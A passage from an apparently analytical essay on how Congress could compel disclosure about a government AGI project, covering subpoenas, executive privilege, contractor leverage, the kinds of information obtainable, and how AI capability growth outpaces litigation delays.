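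Many refusals would fall between these two cases. The director might say that the White House Counsel had not approved his appearance, or that the President might want to claim privilege later. Neither statement is a claim of privilege under *Navarro*, but the Justice Department would probably treat the director as following orders. The committee's best response is to set a deadline for the President to decide and say that it will treat silence as a decision not to claim privilege.

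### If a company ran the project

If the department pays a private AI laboratory to build the system, the committee could subpoena the company for its contract, test results and incident reports. It could also call the company's chief executive, head of safety and outside auditors to testify. Axios' *DOJ seeks to shield Trump advisers from Dem probes* (2026) reports that the Democrats' plans for getting around White House refusals included colleges as well as companies. Colleges could matter here because professors might well advise or work for such a project.

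The company's trade secrets would not excuse it from complying, although a sensible committee would agree to protect them. The President could claim privilege over government secrets in the company's files, and the November 2026 contractor order would apply to the request.

An AI company may be better placed to resist that order than a traditional weapons maker. Biddle recounts Anthropic's bitter public falling-out with the Pentagon in early 2026, which showed that at least one leading laboratory will risk its military business in a dispute. A company with many commercial customers can survive losing a $200 million contract. But an AGI project would cost far more than that, and a laboratory that depended on government money, chips or electricity would be much easier to threaten.

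Congress has better ways to enforce a subpoena against a company than against a department. The Senate can sue a company under a 1978 statute, and in the Backpage case it got a court order about four months after filing. If the company's chief executive is refusing on their own, such an order may settle the dispute. If the President has told the company to refuse, the Justice Department would probably join the case, and the judge would have to consider the privilege claim.

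If a company wanted to cooperate with Congress, the government would be in a harder position because the government would have to sue to stop it, as it did with AT&T.

The committee would also get a second copy of the contract from the company's files. In the argument over "minimal refusal rates," the department and OpenAI each had a copy, and comparing them would presumably have settled the matter in minutes.

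### If the White House ran the project

Congress would have the most difficulty forcing disclosure about a project run by the national security adviser, with a small staff who report to the President. The committee could subpoena the adviser, but the adviser would have the strongest claim under OLC's argument that a President's closest aides are immune from compelled testimony. The Senate could not use a nomination as leverage, because the post does not require its consent.

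Privilege claims would also cover more of the project's documents. In its August 2026 opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel wrote that the presidential communications privilege extends to deliberations among the President's advisers and their staffs, even when the President takes no part. On that view, most of the project's internal email could qualify. The opinion would also help support privilege claims involving outside experts, such as an AI researcher on loan from a company, because it quotes John F. Kennedy on the government's need for people who understand problems of growing "technical difficulty."

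The privilege exists to protect candid advice, but much of what a project produces when it trains and operates an AI system is not advice. A log of the system's actions is not a confidential communication just because White House staff keep it. The more those staff manage a program rather than advise the President, the weaker the claim to confidentiality becomes, and the more the President would have to rely on the national security component of the privilege.

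An aide who refused a subpoena without the President's support could go to prison, as Peter Navarro did. This would rarely happen, because someone who sees the President every day can get his support quickly. Once the President backs the aide, the Justice Department will not prosecute, and a House lawsuit would probably be slow, like the one against Don McGahn, which was filed in 2019 and settled in 2021.

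The committee would do better to look for records outside the White House. A few dozen people cannot train a frontier AI system by themselves, so some department would have to pay for the computing and some company would have to supply it. Both would hold invoices, contracts and security plans that never reached the President, and a committee could seek these by the same means it can use against any department or contractor.

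The committee would also want the project's records to survive until the next administration. According to The Standing's *DOJ opinion declares Presidential Records Act unconstitutional* (2026), Judge John Bates's May 2026 injunction requires most White House staff, including the National Security Council, to comply with the Presidential Records Act but does not directly bind the President or Vice President. A project that either of them ran personally could therefore leave fewer records.

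### What Congress could expect to see

A committee would do better to request different kinds of information about the project separately, because the case for secrecy is much stronger for some than for others. A demand for "all documents" invites a single refusal that covers everything. The forms of access below are estimates based on how earlier disputes ended.

| Information | Likeliest privilege claim | Congress's need | Probable form of access |
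|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | National security component, for details that reveal the project's scale | Very strong: Congress provides the money | Classified totals for the appropriations and armed services committees |
| Capability test results | National security component | Strong, especially if Congress is considering limits or more funding | Closed briefing, then supervised reading of summaries, perhaps with a check against some originals |
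| Safety incidents | Deliberative process for internal reviews; national security component for technical causes | Strong, and strongest if people in the United States were at risk | Redacted reports and interviews with staff |
| Who can command the system | National security component, with an appeal to the President's role as Commander in Chief | Very strong: Congress makes rules for the armed forces | Closed briefing and supervised reading of the written rules, without access codes |
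| Advice to the President | Presidential communications privilege | Usually weak, unless Congress suspects wrongdoing | Little or nothing until a new President takes office |
| Model weights | National security component | Weak: members could learn little from them | No copy; at most, tests by cleared experts at the project's own site |

Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough computers can run the system. A member of Congress who looked at them would see billions of meaningless figures. A committee needs to know how the system behaves, which experts can find out by testing it where it is kept. Congress would lose very little by giving up any claim to the weights at the start, and doing so would remove the administration's best argument.

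Test results are harder for Congress to assess. A summary that says the system is "not capable of" some dangerous task is useful only if the tests were good, and a member reading it in a secure room without an expert cannot judge whether they were. A committee might reasonably accept fewer documents if the executive branch lets two or three cleared specialists read them.

A private arrangement from 2026 suggests how this might work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, but METR could say whether its findings depended on redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions about risk freely and lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic redacted most of the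 evidence METR had found most informative.

For a committee, this would be better than a briefing by the project's own staff, because an outsider would have seen the evidence and could warn about gaps. Members would still have to take the outsider's word for a good deal, and METR itself wrote that much of the redacted evidence could support several interpretations. The committee should also not leave redactions entirely to the project. The method from the *AT&T* case, checking a random sample of redacted documents against the originals, would suit incident reports well.

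The rules on who can command the system are probably the most important item in the table and one of the easiest to disclose safely. The committee would want to know whether one person can give the system an order that nobody else sees, whether the system or its operators can refuse an unlawful order, and who can change those rules. The answers wouldn't help a foreign laboratory build its own system, but they might show an adversary whom to bribe or threaten, which is a reason to hear them in a closed session.

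Some of this information is not inherently secret. The name of the officer who runs Maven was public until recently, and Vincent quotes a former official who called transparency "a must" because AI is now so involved in planning and carrying out missions. A committee could ask for names and job titles in an open hearing and make the administration explain why it had stopped publishing them.

### The case for secrecy and Congress's reply

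The strongest argument for keeping an AGI project from Congress is that its secrets are unusually easy to steal and impossible to take back. A country that stole the design of an atomic bomb in 1945 still had to build factories to make plutonium or enrich uranium, but a country that copied an AI system's weights would need only computers to run it. A training method might leak even more easily, since a member of Congress could remember one that fits in a sentence and repeat it outside the secure room.

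Companies already withhold details that could help their competitors. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers." A government would have a stronger reason for caution if its rivals were hostile states. It might also want to hide the project's existence, because an adversary that learned of it could speed up its own work or try to sabotage the American project.

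Administration lawyers would also argue that sharing secrets with Congress carries special risks. The executive branch cannot vet members or prosecute them for what they say on the floor, and the Pike Committee's report leaked. The Office of Legal Counsel quotes John Jay, later the first Chief Justice, who wrote during the debate over ratifying the Constitution that some informants "would rely on the secrecy of the president" but not on that of the Senate, and even less on that of "a large popular assembly."

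Congress can answer most of this fairly well. Jay was defending the President's role in negotiating treaties and was worried about foreign informants, not discussing a domestic program funded by appropriations. Congress has also kept nuclear secrets for decades. An AGI project would already have thousands of engineers, guards and suppliers who could betray it, so ten more people with clearances would add little danger.

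The risk of theft is a very persuasive reason to withhold weights and training methods, which Congress can do without, but it is almost no reason to withhold the budget, the chain of command or the details of an accident that has already happened. An administration that cited the danger of stolen weights to withhold an accident report would be relying on confusion between these two kinds of information.

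The one argument Congress cannot fully answer is about hiding the project's existence, because even a careful inquiry increases the number of people who know. The usual compromise of telling only a few leaders protects the secret, but eight members without expert staff cannot supervise a technical program. If Forethought is right about the danger of exclusive access, keeping the circle as small as possible also creates a security risk.

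### How quickly the answers would go out of date

McGahn testified 774 days, or about 25.4 months, after the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed him. AI changes a great deal in that time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR study, found that the "time horizon" of AI systems was doubling about every 3.6 months. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by the hours a skilled person would need.

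Public models had reached about 27 hours on METR's newer tasks by November 2026. If that figure kept doubling every 3.6 months for the 25.4 months that McGahn held out, it would double about seven times and reach roughly 3,500 hours, or about twenty months of full-time work by one person.

So a committee that subpoenaed test results in January 2027 and waited as long would receive an accurate description of a system that the project had probably replaced several times. It might then write a law that did not fit the current system. A President who only wanted to keep Congress from influencing the project would not need to win in court, because losing after a long delay would have the same effect.

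The calculation does not show that the new system would be 128 times as intelligent or as dangerous. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and succeeding at half of them is a low standard for important work. Progress on work that requires judgment has been slower. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that the models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. The figures also describe public models, and a secret project could be ahead of or behind them.

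The trend could also slow down if money or electricity ran short, or speed up if AI took over more of the research. The measurements are uncertain too, though the growth rate is less uncertain than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for errors in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. A 10 percent error either way would give between 6.4 and 7.8 doublings over McGahn's delay, or growth by a factor of about 85 to 230. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3. The reanalysis also could not rule out bias from METR using stronger people to time the harder tasks.

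How long each kind of information stays useful matters more to a committee than these uncertainties. Test results go out of date fastest. Spending records and the rules on command stay useful much longer, and an accident report from 2027 would still be worth reading in 2029. If the House has to sue, it should sue over records that will stay useful and find another way to track what the system can do.

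Bargaining is one such way. Gerald Ford's dispute with the Pike Committee over covert action records lasted about five weeks, a third of the time the horizon takes to double at METR's rate. A law requiring regular reports would be better still if the reports came often enough. At that rate, the horizon would grow about tenfold between annual reports but would not quite double between quarterly ones.
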